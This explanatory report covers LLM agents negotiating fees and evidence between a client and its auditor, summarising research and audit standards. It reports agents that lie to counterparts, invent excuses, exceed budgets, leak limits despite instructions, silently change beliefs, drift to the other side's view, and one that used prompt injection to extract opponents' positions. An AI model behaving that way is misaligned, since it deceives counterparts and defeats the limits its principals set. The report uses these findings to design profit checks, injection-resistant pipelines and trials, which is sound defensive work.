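Liang and Xu call patience the strongest influence on the division, responsible for 90% of the variation they could explain. But the factors they compared explain only about 15% of the total variation in the buyer's share. A firm could use them to predict the average over many deals, but not the result of a single deal.

A firm can also tell its agent to act more or less patiently than the firm is. When the true patience was 0.9, giving the agent a lower figure improved the average result for five of the nine models as buyers, but for none as sellers. Both agents knew the stated figures in these tests, which wouldn't usually be true between two firms. The results don't provide a general rule for setting a mandate, but they suggest testing several settings on the model the firm will use.

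### Deals that lose money

Liang and Xu told every agent to reject any deal that would lose money, but two of the three baseline models often accepted such deals. With GPT-4o-mini, 36.2% of deals lost money for one side, and with Qwen2.5-14B, 20.0% did. Both are older models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. The third, Gemini 2.5 Flash, has such a stage, and only 2.9% of its deals lost money.

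The agents sounded confident while making these mistakes. One buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units that would bring in about $2,161, reasoning that the offer left it a small profit. A seller offered 45 units for $900 and assured the buyer that this covered its costs, but the units would cost $1,350 to make.

Liang and Xu conclude that firms using weaker models need automated profit checks on both sides, while stronger models need only lighter monitoring. Firms have good reason to check the stronger models too. The flagship models made no loss-making deals in 720 negotiations, but a true rate of 0.1% would produce that result about half the time. In the 1,440 negotiations between flagship models from different companies, three deals lost money, all with Alibaba's model as the seller.

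A profit check is also easy to implement. The oven maker's software can block its agent from accepting a cut below £8,000, and the audit firm's software can block any cut above £20,000.

Agents probably accept fewer losing deals when they are given their limit than when they have to work it out. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) gave agents on five models their exact limits and ran 15,000 negotiations over ordinary goods. In a third of these, no price could have suited both sides. With any model, sellers accepted a loss in at most 2.3% of those cases and buyers in at most 0.4%. These agents had instructions to compare each price with their limit before acting. Liang and Xu's buyers had to estimate their revenue from uncertain demand, which leaves more room for error. The two studies also used different models,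 so the limits may not explain the whole gap.

A firm needs to enforce its agent's price limit even when the agent knows it. In early trials, Deng and colleagues found that agents would compromise on their minimum price, sometimes treating it as a target. Repeatedly telling the agents that the limit was absolute nearly always stopped this, but software that blocks any deal below the minimum is more dependable.

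A profit check stops losses but can't improve a poor deal. If the oven maker's agent accepts a cut of £8,001, the deal passes the check but leaves the auditor almost the entire gain. The check also depends on the £8,000 figure, so someone in the finance team has to make sure it is correct.

### Checking messages before delivery

A profit check protects one firm's limit. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose a program that sits between the two agents and checks whether they are following the rules of the negotiation. As they point out, A2A carries the messages but does nothing to make the bargaining fair or efficient. Their program would work as follows:

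1. The firms choose a bargaining procedure and write its rules in a form that software can check. For example, every offer must have a turn number and a deadline, and every acceptance must name the offer it accepts.
2. The program reads each message before the other agent receives it.
3. If a message breaks a firm rule, perhaps by changing the deadline, the program returns it with an explanation.
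4. If a message looks like a mistake, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its last one, the program adds a warning and delivers it.
5. The program records every message and what it did with it.

In a fee negotiation, it would return a bare "Agreed" and ask the agent which offer it meant.

Albayaydh and Zhao report a protocol and results from small tests. They ran 30 negotiations for each of two Meta Llama models under each set of rules. Two agents had to divide 100 units of each of two goods. The agents preferred different goods, and each valued its preferred good twice as highly as the other good, so the best deal was for each to take all of the good it preferred. Splitting both goods evenly would achieve only 75% of the possible value.

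| Share of possible value, when the agents agreed | Free text | Structured messages | Structured messages with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

With structured messages, every negotiation ended in agreement. Adding the checks hardly changed the average value but made the results more consistent. The standard deviation fell from 15.2 to 8.3 percentage points with the smaller model. With the larger model it fell only from 6.6 to 5.8, a drop that could easily be chance in 30 trials. Even with the checks, the agents missed about a fifth of the possible value.

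A second test used a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidders have no reason to lie about what the item is worth to them. The bidder who valued the item most won every time. But that bidder, whose true value was 90, bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout and in only one of 30 with Llama 3.1 8B. So agents may not be honest even when they have no reason to lie. In a third test, three agents had to divide tasks among themselves. They reached agreement in only one of 24 attempts, partly because of flaws in the test's design.

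Albayaydh and Zhao never had the two models negotiate with each other, and they didn't measure how much time or money the checks would add. Their program can't detect a false statement in a message that follows the rules. If the oven maker's agent claims that overtime will cost £18,000, the program delivers the claim whether or not it is true.

A program that belongs to the oven maker can store the £8,000 limit and enforce it, but one that the two firms share should contain only the public rules, unless both trust its operator with their limits. If they do, the operator could simply work out the deal for them.

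### Choosing a procedure

The two firms can let their agents bargain in free text, restrict them to structured offers, or give their figures to a neutral operator that applies a fixed rule.

| Procedure | What it reveals | Main cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | Hints about each side's limit, some of them false | Doubt about what counts as an offer | The firms don't yet know what they could trade |
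| Structured offers | Each offer, and how quickly each side gives way | Agreeing on the form, and missing any option it leaves out | The terms are known, such as a fee and a date |
| Neutral operator | From a yes or no to the other side's exact figure, depending on the rule | Finding an operator both trust, and losing some good deals | The same small bargain comes up often |

Free text can help agents find a deal. When Liang and Xu repeated their main test with numbers only, the agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4% and the share of possible value captured fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. Free text also lets agents propose solutions that nobody planned. The oven maker might be able to send just the purchase ledger on 10 January, at a cost of £2,000, and save the auditor £15,000. The firms would then have £13,000 to share instead of £12,000, but agents could not propose this on a form with one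 box for the fee cut.

On the other hand, agents that write freely often reveal their private information. Liang and Xu had another language model classify the buyers' messages. Buyers with high demand told the truth about it, directly or by implication, in 48% of their messages, although this weakened their position, and were deceptive in 4%. In more than half of all turns, agents on either side appealed to fairness while their private reasoning concerned only their own gain. No person checked these labels, so the percentages are rough.

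It can also be hard to tell what the agents agreed. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a price in a conversation could be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Albayaydh and Zhao's software reported three failures in one set of 30 free-text negotiations, but when they read the transcripts, they found that two of the three had ended in agreements that the software missed because of how the agents worded them.

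Bergemann and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping offers apart from messages. An agent makes or accepts an offer through a separate command, and nothing it writes in a message is binding. The firms could do the same and keep most of the benefit of free text. The form still has to define its terms. Liang and Xu found four contracts in which GPT-4o-mini had entered the price per unit where the total payment belonged. For the audit, the form should state whether the fee cut is before or after value added tax.

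A neutral operator can hide more, but only with the right rule. Under the halfway rule, a deal reveals each side's figure to the other. If the auditor submitted £15,833 and the cut is £14,333, the auditor can work out that the client submitted £12,833. It could then estimate the client's true cost and use that estimate the following year.

Alternatively, the operator can announce a fixed cut, say £15,000, and ask each firm privately whether it accepts. The deal goes ahead if both say yes. Neither firm can gain by lying, and neither learns the other's exact figure. But the firms miss every deal in which £15,000 is too little for the client or too much for the auditor. When both figures can be anything up to £30,000, this rule captures 75% of the possible gain, compared with 84% under the halfway rule with shading. Both rules work only if the firms accept "no deal" as final. If they go back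 to haggling, they will treat the sealed figures as opening bids.

None of these procedures suits a disputed figure in the accounts, because the accounting rules limit what the figure can be. For a single early delivery worth £12,000, a neutral operator is probably too much trouble. Structured offers, with room for comments and a profit check on each side, should be enough.

An audit firm that wants early records from thousands of clients could avoid bargaining by publishing one fee cut that each client can accept or refuse, but it would probably set the cut too low. If early delivery saves the firm £20,000 per client, and clients' costs of delivering early are spread evenly between nothing and £30,000, the firm earns the most by offering £10,000. Clients with costs between £10,000 and £20,000 would then deliver late, even though a larger cut for any one of them would have left both that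 client and the firm better off.

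## Unequal skill, persuasion and leaked information

Suppose the two firms let their agents propose next year's audit fee. The audit firm would accept as little as £350,000, and the oven maker would pay up to £420,000. After nine courteous messages, the agents propose £358,000. The fee is above the audit firm's limit, every offer follows the agreed form, and the partner who has to approve the fee finds nothing wrong. But the oven maker has kept £62,000 of the £70,000 between the two firms' limits.

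As in the MACH Alliance's tent trial, the partner can't tell from the log that the deal was poor, because the other side's limit is private. To find out, the partner would have to see what another agent could have got from the same client. Researchers have made that comparison many times, though with used bicycles, cars and job offers instead of audits.

### One market, two models

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the AI company ran among 69 of its staff in December 2025. Its Claude model interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office's messaging system without consulting the people they represented. In the run that was binding, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the staff then handed over the goods.

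Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead, and nobody knew who had which model.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. Across all four runs, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each gap is roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

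The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. Chance could easily produce that split, although a sample of 28 may also be too small to detect a modest preference. A firm that negotiates one fee with one agent would not even have a second result to compare.

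Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. The participants were colleagues with little at stake, so tough instructions might matter more between firms.

One agent excused a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. That is odd but harmless among colleagues, but if the oven maker's agent invented a reason for a late delivery note, the company would have given its auditor a false explanation in a message that looked ordinary.

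### Broken budgets

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models bargained over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had a budget that ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no sensible deal existed, and both agents had instructions to walk away.

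| Model | Bought above its budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

No model exceeded a budget that was at or above the retail price. Models overspent when they should have left without a deal. OpenAI's o3 was the best bargainer overall, but it exceeded its budget more often than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so a firm can't assume that an agent that gets good prices will also respect the firm's limits.

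To measure the cost of a weak agent, the researchers started with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides and replaced one with a weaker model. When the weaker model was the seller, the average price fell by 7% to 14%. The seller's profit must have fallen by a larger percentage, because the wholesale cost stayed the same. When the weaker model was the buyer, the price rose by only 1% to 2%. These averages cover just 39 products and conditions that every pairing completed, and the average price was about $1.4 million, so a few houses probably largely determine them.

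Buyers also bargained less when they had a generous budget. Many accepted the first price they could afford, so the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the most favourable budget than with the tightest. Some weaker buyers even paid more than the retail price, because they revealed their budget when the seller asked and the seller then quoted a price close to it.

### Warm agents and ruthless ones

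In Anthropic's market, agents' results depended on the model they used and hardly at all on their instructions. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a tournament in which every agent used GPT-4o-mini, so only the instructions could affect the results. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write the instructions. Every agent negotiated with every other over a chair, a lease and a job, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The version published in June 2026 covers more than 180,000, according to GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

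Another language model scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and competitiveness). Warm agents reached deals more often and earned more overall in the lease and job negotiations, although they took a smaller share of the deals they made. Dominant agents took a larger share but created less value with the other side.

An entrant called "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it did poorly for itself. The overall winner had to work through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the top 7% for the value it claimed.

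An agent's manner can matter even more when it is extreme. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), two GPT-4o agents told to be disagreeable reached agreement only 1% of the time. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) reports that angry buyers won larger concessions but rarely closed a deal, while happy buyers closed the most deals, but on worse terms.

An audit firm might reasonably want a warm agent to discuss timetables and fees, but it should be more careful about using one to ask for evidence. Warm agents did well in the tournament mainly by avoiding deadlock, but an auditor's agent should sometimes leave a request open and pass it to a person.

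### Against business students

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared agents with students who had just finished a negotiation course at an American business school. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, OpenAI's GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gain and the students took 39.7%. The students were always the sellers, so the roles may explain part of GPT-5's lead. In 40 negotiations over a job offer with several terms, the students took 53.8%, which is too close to half to count as a win. They had received extra coaching for that task, and GPT-5 had extra software to help it track the other side's wishes and plan.

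The researchers also ran 13 models against one another and had a language model look for lies in the transcripts. The lie rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok 4. The rate often rose when the agents negotiated only over price. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 23% in negotiations with several terms to 50%. Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to take slightly more of the gain.

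A firm that picks its agent by the prices the agent negotiates may therefore pick one that lies. A bluff about a fee may be tolerable, but an agent in the habit of bluffing shouldn't explain the accounts to an auditor. This is another reason to have separate agents negotiate the fee and handle the evidence.

### What newer models may change

Newer models have since replaced most of the models tested in these contests. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4o-mini from 2024, while the strongest models in PieArena and Anthropic's market came out in the second half of 2025. Some of the failures are already disappearing. PieArena's score for correct calculation was 5.4% for GPT-4.1 and 100% for GPT-5.2, released later the same year, and a buyer's agent that calculates correctly should accept fewer losing deals.

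Newer models can still bargain badly. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a negotiation in which a seller's agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 rejected a final price that would have earned it 3.6 and the buyer 0.6, so both earned nothing. One negotiation is not enough to tell how often this happens.

Better models also won't make the two sides equal unless both firms use equally good ones. Even among the flagship models Liang and Xu tested, swapping which one bought and which one sold changed the split. A large audit firm will probably have a stronger agent than many of its clients, and the clients may have no way of knowing this.

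### Knowing what the other side wants

A good negotiator finds out what the other side cares about and uses it to get better terms. *When Agents Meet*, a Salesforce post by Venkit, Wu and colleagues (4 December 2026), reported that agents identified the other side's priorities with over 70% accuracy but traded concessions poorly. When sellers' agents knew the buyers' priorities, the sellers got worse terms and the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 22%.

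Salesforce sells software for building agents, so the research behind these figures matters. The figures come from *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026). Two agents running on Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, colour, warranty and delivery date. In some trials, one or both agents received a ranked list of what the other side wanted. The 70% figure is for agents that had this list, so they were partly repeating information they had been given.

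The researchers scored each result from 0, the worst terms an agent could accept, to 1, its ideal. Each row covers 100 trials.

| Who had the other side's list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The list helped the buyer most when the seller had it. Sellers used it to offer buyers what they wanted and got little in return. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice 63% to 91% of the time. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior got almost the same price as those who didn't, within $1,000 on average. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

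The rise in failed deals is much less certain. If the true failure rates were equal, a gap as large as the one between 13% and 22% would appear about 9% of the time in samples of this size. In a second experiment with the same set-up and no lists, only 5% of negotiations failed. In a repeat of the main experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the failure rate went from 11% to 10%. The buyer's gain was almost the same, at 0.070 with DeepSeek-R1 compared with 0.069 in the original experiment.

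The instructions may also have made the agents too agreeable. Sellers were told never to give anything away for free, but also that making a deal was important and that almost any deal was better than none. A firm that copies such wording into its own agent's instructions risks making the agent concede too much.

Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix the problem by making each agent write down what it would give and what it wanted in return before every offer, but this didn't make the deals more efficient. In one exchange, the buyer offered a larger down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller offered accessories in reply if the allowance went back to $5,000. The exchange made no progress, although each offer made sense on its own.

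Training may work better than instructions. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small model to infer the other side's preferences and predict its next move. The model scored 0.525 on negotiation, compared with 0.495 after ordinary training on the same mix of tasks.

Agents can even fail to get an outcome that both sides want. In the 160 negotiations of *Mind or Message?* (2026), the agents nearly always reached a deal, but they lost 20.5% of the value available to them. In each negotiation, both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, but the agents missed that outcome in 76.6% of deals. For example, the oven maker and its auditor might both want to move a warehouse visit to February, while their agents compromise on late January.

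### Agents that change sides

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, studied agents that gradually take on the other side's role. They ran more than 2,500 conversations with models from several large suppliers and found this drift in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and task. Models that reason before answering drifted in 32.8% of conversations, and more reasoning didn't help. The drift appeared after about seven turns by the agents. Requiring structured replies cut the rate to 9%.

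In a sale, a buyer's agent that drifts may argue for a higher price than its owner wants to pay. Drift could do more damage in an audit. After ten messages about the £1.5 million oven order, the auditor's agent might write, "We recognised the sale in December because the customer had accepted the terms." The sentence is fluent and on topic, but the agent is presenting the client's argument as the auditor's own. If another agent copies it into a working paper, the explanation will seem to the reviewer to come from the audit team.

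The firms should therefore keep exchanges short and use forms. The audit firm can also start each query in a fresh conversation that contains the records and the question but none of the earlier small talk.

### Persuasion that leaves no record

An agent can also change its mind without saying so. Venkit and colleagues ran 4,400 simulations of social networks with 18 to 42 members, in which one or two agents tried to persuade the rest. A single persuader could shift a whole network, because the agents it convinced repeated the argument. Agents admitted changing their minds in fewer than 0.2% of messages, but the researchers checked their beliefs and found that many had changed.

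Adding a second persuader on the opposite side polarised 57.8% of agents on GPT-4o, about three times the rate with one persuader. These were public feeds on general topics, so the percentages are weak evidence about two firms discussing an invoice. The way the argument spread is more relevant, because an audit platform also passes work from agent to agent. If the client's agent convinces the auditor's testing agent that a late delivery note is a clerical error, the agent that writes the working paper may receive only that conclusion.

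The audit firm can guard against this by having its agent write down a conclusion based on the source records before it reads the client's explanation. To change that conclusion later, the agent must name a record that justifies the change, so a polite argument alone is not enough. Each later agent should receive the records as well as the conclusion.

In another Salesforce test, with six models and 450 scenarios, images made sales pitches about 17% more effective. A misleading image also swayed the models more than a written description of it did. Auditors receive much of their evidence as images, such as scanned delivery notes and photographs of stock, so a firm that tests its agent only with typed text will miss this weakness.

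### Leaks in polite replies

If the oven maker's agent learns that the audit firm would accept £350,000, it can offer £351,000 and refuse to move. If the two agents had met in the middle, the fee would have been £385,000, so the leak costs the audit firm £34,000.

Telling an agent to keep the figure secret doesn't reliably work. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers' agents running on three small OpenAI models often revealed their lowest price early, although their instructions forbade it. *MAGPIE* (2025) compared agents given a list of what not to disclose with agents that had to infer it. The list reduced leakage by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

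Many leaks are hard to recognise. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes replies that are well written and on task but include a supporting fact nobody asked for. For example, the auditor's agent might write, "Please send these six files first, as we're reviewing only orders above £50,000 by hand." This leak is worse than revealing a fee limit, because the client now knows the auditor's review threshold and could keep a false sale below it.

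The oven maker can keep its fee limit secret, but not records that the auditor is entitled to see. Its rules for the agent should list the specific information to keep secret, because a general instruction to protect the company could lead the agent to withhold evidence.

A counterpart can also find out a limit without a direct leak, by asking questions such as "Would you consider £385,000?" and getting an honest yes or no. Each answer halves the range, so seven questions can locate a limit within a £70,000 range to within £1,000. The firm can stop this by having its agent respond only to binding offers. The client would then have to offer £385,000 to test that figure, and would have to pay it if the agent accepted.

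### Instructions hidden in what the other side sends

A language model reads both its owner's instructions and the other side's messages as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection is an attack that uses text the model treats as an instruction. In Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament, the agent that claimed the most value used this attack to make opponents reveal their positions. It ranked in the bottom 4% for the impression it left on opponents, which hurt its overall score, but a firm that wants only one deal might not care about that impression. The overall winner's instructions included protection against attempts to extract its strategy.

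None of these contests tested hostile text inside a supplied document, which is the more likely danger in an audit. An auditor's agent reads thousands of files chosen by the client. Many of them originally came from suppliers or customers, so the client may pass on a hostile file without knowing it. A file may also contain text that a person looking at the page can't see.

A filter that searches for suspicious wording will catch some attacks, but attackers can reword them. It is safer to limit what a successful attack could achieve. The audit firm can divide the work as follows:

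1. A reading agent opens each file. It has no secrets, can't send messages and can't use any other tools.
2. It fills in a fixed form with fields such as the supplier, date, amount and order number.
3. Ordinary software rejects any entry of the wrong type, such as a sentence in the date field.
4. The agent that deals with the client sees only the form, and a person can open the original.
5. If the text that the software extracts differs from what a person can see on the page, the file goes to the audit team.

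This prevents instructions in a file from controlling the agent that holds the secrets. A hostile file could still make the reading agent enter the wrong date, which would be accepted because it has the right format. The auditor therefore needs to compare entries with bank and warehouse records as much as before. Hidden instructions are also a reason to look harder at whoever supplied the file, so the software should keep the original and raise a query rather than quietly remove them.

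### Keeping secrets and limits out of the agent

An agent can't reveal a price limit it has never seen. *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), from the technology company Cognizant, describes a demonstration in which agents look for products and discuss them, but ordinary code holds each side's price limit. The seller's code submits a sealed bid, and the language model never chooses the numbers. If the buyer's ceiling is $1,000 and the seller's floor is $910, the code sets the price halfway between them, at $955. The buyer then has to approve the purchase in a separate step.

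This protects the limits from leaks and persuasion, but each side can still gain by misstating its limit, as with any halfway rule. Cognizant's method also handles only price. If the oven maker and its auditor want to trade a delivery date against the fee, someone must first decide what each date is worth.

A firm that wants its agent to bargain can give it a target and a working limit, and keep the true limit in separate software. The audit firm might tell its agent to aim for £400,000 and go no lower than £380,000, while the software blocks anything below £350,000. The results of Zhu, Sun and colleagues suggest that an agent with a tighter limit may bargain harder. But if the client can't pay more than £370,000, the agent will miss a deal that both firms would want. A person should therefore look at each deadlock and decide whether to lower the working limit.

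Secrets are harder to withhold from an agent when it needs them for its work. A purchasing agent may need to know how much stock is left to judge an offer, even though the supplier mustn't find out. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes checking outgoing messages in software outside the agent. The software would check who will receive the message, whether it contains restricted information, and whether it commits the firm to anything. It can easily catch "our limit is £350,000", but it may miss "we would need to take this to the partner at that level", from which an alert client can infer that the limit is close.

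For evidence requests, the audit firm can avoid most of this difficulty by dividing the knowledge between two agents. One knows the materiality threshold and the reasons for choosing each invoice. The other writes to the client and gets only a list of invoice numbers and a deadline, so it can't reveal those reasons if the client's agent asks for them.

### Trial runs

A firm should test its agent against opponents whose limits it knows, because only then can it see how much the agent left on the table. The written mandate tells the firm what counts as a breach, and the trials show how often one happens. For the oven maker and its auditor, the trials might look like this:

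| Trial | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Fee talks against stronger, weaker and differently made models | Average share of the gain |
| An opponent whose limit makes any deal a loss | How often the agent still agrees |
| An opponent that keeps asking for the limit, with growing urgency | Messages that state or hint at it |
| A long, friendly exchange about a disputed sale | Any message that argues the other side's case |
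| The same file with and without a planted instruction | Any difference in what the agent does |
| A missing invoice and a plausible substitute | Whether the auditor's agent still marks the invoice as missing |

An audit firm could take some parts of its own test from published ones. PieArena screened its models with a negotiation in which no deal could suit both sides. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) uses simulated opponents with hidden limits and scores any price beyond the agent's own limit as worse than no deal. In an example from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an agent has to sell a car listed at $15,000 without revealing that the owner would take $12,000. The buyer opens by asking for the lowest price and keeps pressing over several turns. An audit firm could run the same test with a fee instead of a car.

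The opponents should differ in manner as well as skill, because an agent that resists a rude opponent may still give way to a charming one. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) points out that researchers can set an agent's warmth and dominance in small steps and hold them steady, which they can't do with people.

One good result proves little, because the same agent can get different prices from the same opponent. Suppose fees vary between runs with a standard deviation of £15,000, and the firm wants to detect a £5,000 difference between two versions of its agent. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the firm needs:

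runs per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15,000 ÷ 5,000)² ≈ 141

Vaccaro and colleagues reached a similar figure using a different method. In their simulations, 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were usually enough to pick the same winner consistently.

A guessing test can reveal hints, which are harder to count than prices. The firm runs 20 negotiations with a limit of £350,000 and 20 with a limit of £380,000, using the same opponent. It then shows someone the opening messages from each negotiation, without the final fee, and asks which limit the agent had. Someone guessing at random should get about 20 of the 40 right, and would get 26 or more right only about 4% of the time. A score that high therefore suggests that the agent is giving its limit away, even if it never states the figure.

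An audit firm can test for persuasion by changing one thing at a time. *Mind or Message?* froze its transcripts and asked agents about them 2,880 times, with a single change each time. Changing a message's tone had relatively little effect on what agents thought the other side wanted, while changing the agent's own stake had a much larger one. The firm could give its agent the same delivery note with a friendly explanation, a curt one and none at all. The agent should reach the same conclusion each time, because the records are identical.

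The firm writes these opponents itself, so they will use only the tricks its staff have thought of. The firm should add real exchanges from earlier audits, particularly ones that misled a person, and let people outside the project try to trick the agent.

A supplier may also replace the model behind an agent during an audit, and the earlier trial results then come from an agent the firm no longer uses. The firm should keep the same version for the whole audit if its supplier allows it, and otherwise repeat the trials before the new version contacts a client.

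## Settling a disputed figure in the accounts

An auditor and a client can also disagree about a figure that nobody can look up. At 31 December the oven maker's customers owe it £30 million, and some of them won't pay. The company has to estimate the loss and deduct it from this year's profit. Its estimate is £1.5 million.

Of this, £1.2 million covers ordinary late payers, and the auditor accepts that part. The other £300,000 covers a hotel chain that owes £2 million and had missed two payments by December. The finance director expects to lose only 15% of that debt, because the chain's owner told her on the phone that he would pay nearly all of it.

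The auditor's agent asks for the records behind the 15%. The client's agent sends the chain's file, which includes a February letter from the chain's advisers offering creditors 60p in the pound if the chain can sell two hotels by the summer, and 30p if it can't. The audit team compares both outcomes with recent hotel sales and finds them reasonable. A loss of 40% to 70% on £2 million is £0.8 million to £1.4 million. With the £1.2 million for everyone else, the evidence supports setting aside £2.0 million to £2.6 million.

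### From a range to a misstatement

The international standard on auditing estimates is ISA 540, and the current British edition is the FRC's *ISA (UK) 540* (2025). Australia's version conforms with the international one, and its guidance, AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, explains how to measure the error. If the company's figure falls outside the auditor's range, the misstatement is the distance to the nearest point of the range:

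misstatement = £2.0m − £1.5m = £0.5m

The American rule, in PCAOB's *AS 2810*, also measures the misstatement from the "closest reasonable estimate". PCAOB's *AU Section 9312A*, an archived interpretation, contains almost the same dispute. The auditor's range for bad debts is $130,000 to $160,000 and the company has recorded $110,000, so the misstatement is $20,000.

Auditors measure from the nearest end of the range because every figure in it is reasonable, and managers are entitled to choose any of them. If the evidence instead supported a single figure, say £2.3 million, the misstatement would be the £0.8 million difference between that figure and the managers' figure.

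The low end of the range therefore matters more than any other number in the dispute, and an agent could give way on it without appearing to concede anything. Suppose the auditor's agent treats the owner's phone call as evidence that the chain might pay 75p in the pound. The smallest reasonable loss on the hotel debt drops to £0.5 million, so the range starts at £1.7 million and the misstatement shrinks to £0.2 million, or to zero if the agent accepts 85p.

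ISA 540 requires the auditor to have evidence that both ends of the range are reasonable, but not evidence for each figure in between. A range several times as wide as materiality can be appropriate, particularly at a bank or an insurer. But under the guidance, a wide range may be a reason to reconsider whether the evidence is good enough.

### Adding up what remains

The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025) requires the auditor to list every misstatement found that isn't "clearly trivial", which is a much smaller category than "not material". The auditor must ask managers to correct everything on the list. If they refuse, the auditor must find out why, tell the board what remains uncorrected and ask again. In the United States, AS 2810 requires the auditor to report the misstatements to managers so that they can correct them, but doesn't require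 the auditor to ask for corrections.

The auditor then decides whether the uncorrected misstatements are material, individually or together. ISA 450 suggests sorting them into three kinds. Factual ones are beyond doubt, judgmental ones come from managers' unreasonable judgements, and projected ones are estimated for a whole population from a sample.

The error in the hotel debt is judgmental. Suppose the auditor also tested 25 of 2,500 similar supplier invoices and found a £3,000 December cost recorded in January. Scaling that up to all 2,500 invoices gives a projected error of £300,000, which also goes on the list. The judgmental and projected errors both overstate profit.

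Before judging the total, the auditor must also check that the materiality threshold still suits the company's actual results. The £0.5 million threshold is 5% of a £10 million profit. If the final profit were £9.5 million, the threshold at the same percentage would be £475,000, and the hotel debt alone would exceed it.

### Why halfway is the wrong answer

Two agents instructed to close open points might settle on £1.75 million, halfway between the company's figure and the bottom of the auditor's range. That leaves £0.25 million uncorrected, which is half of materiality. The £0.3 million error is also below materiality by itself, but the two amounts add up to £0.55 million, so the accounts are materially wrong.

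| Amount set aside | Uncorrected on customer debts | Other error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1.5m | £0.5m | £0.3m | £0.8m |
| £1.75m | £0.25m | £0.3m | £0.55m |
| £1.9m | £0.1m | £0.3m | £0.4m |
| £2.0m | None | £0.3m | £0.3m |

At £1.9 million the total falls below the threshold, but that alone doesn't justify settling there. The auditor has tested only part of the records, and undetected errors could push the £0.4 million over the threshold. When the total approaches materiality, ISA 450 requires the auditor to consider whether the audit plan needs to change, and that usually means more testing.

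The halfway figure also has no evidence to support it. Setting aside £1.75 million implies that the hotel chain will pay 72.5p in the pound, which neither the advisers nor the chain's owner has suggested. And a company that expects the auditor to split the difference can start lower. If the oven maker had set aside £1.0 million, halfway to £2.0 million would be the £1.5 million that the auditor is now disputing.

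The auditor's range should change only because of evidence. If the chain sells a hotel in March and raises its offer, the range should move. An argument such as "we've come up by £250,000, so you should come down" isn't evidence. The company may still choose any figure from £2.0 million to £2.6 million.

Size isn't the only test either. Suppose the company's bank loan requires a profit of at least £9.8 million. Correcting the remaining £0.25 million would reduce the £10 million profit to £9.75 million, so the error hides a breach of the loan terms. ISA 450 and AS 2810 both list loan covenants and managers' bonuses among the reasons why a small misstatement can be material.

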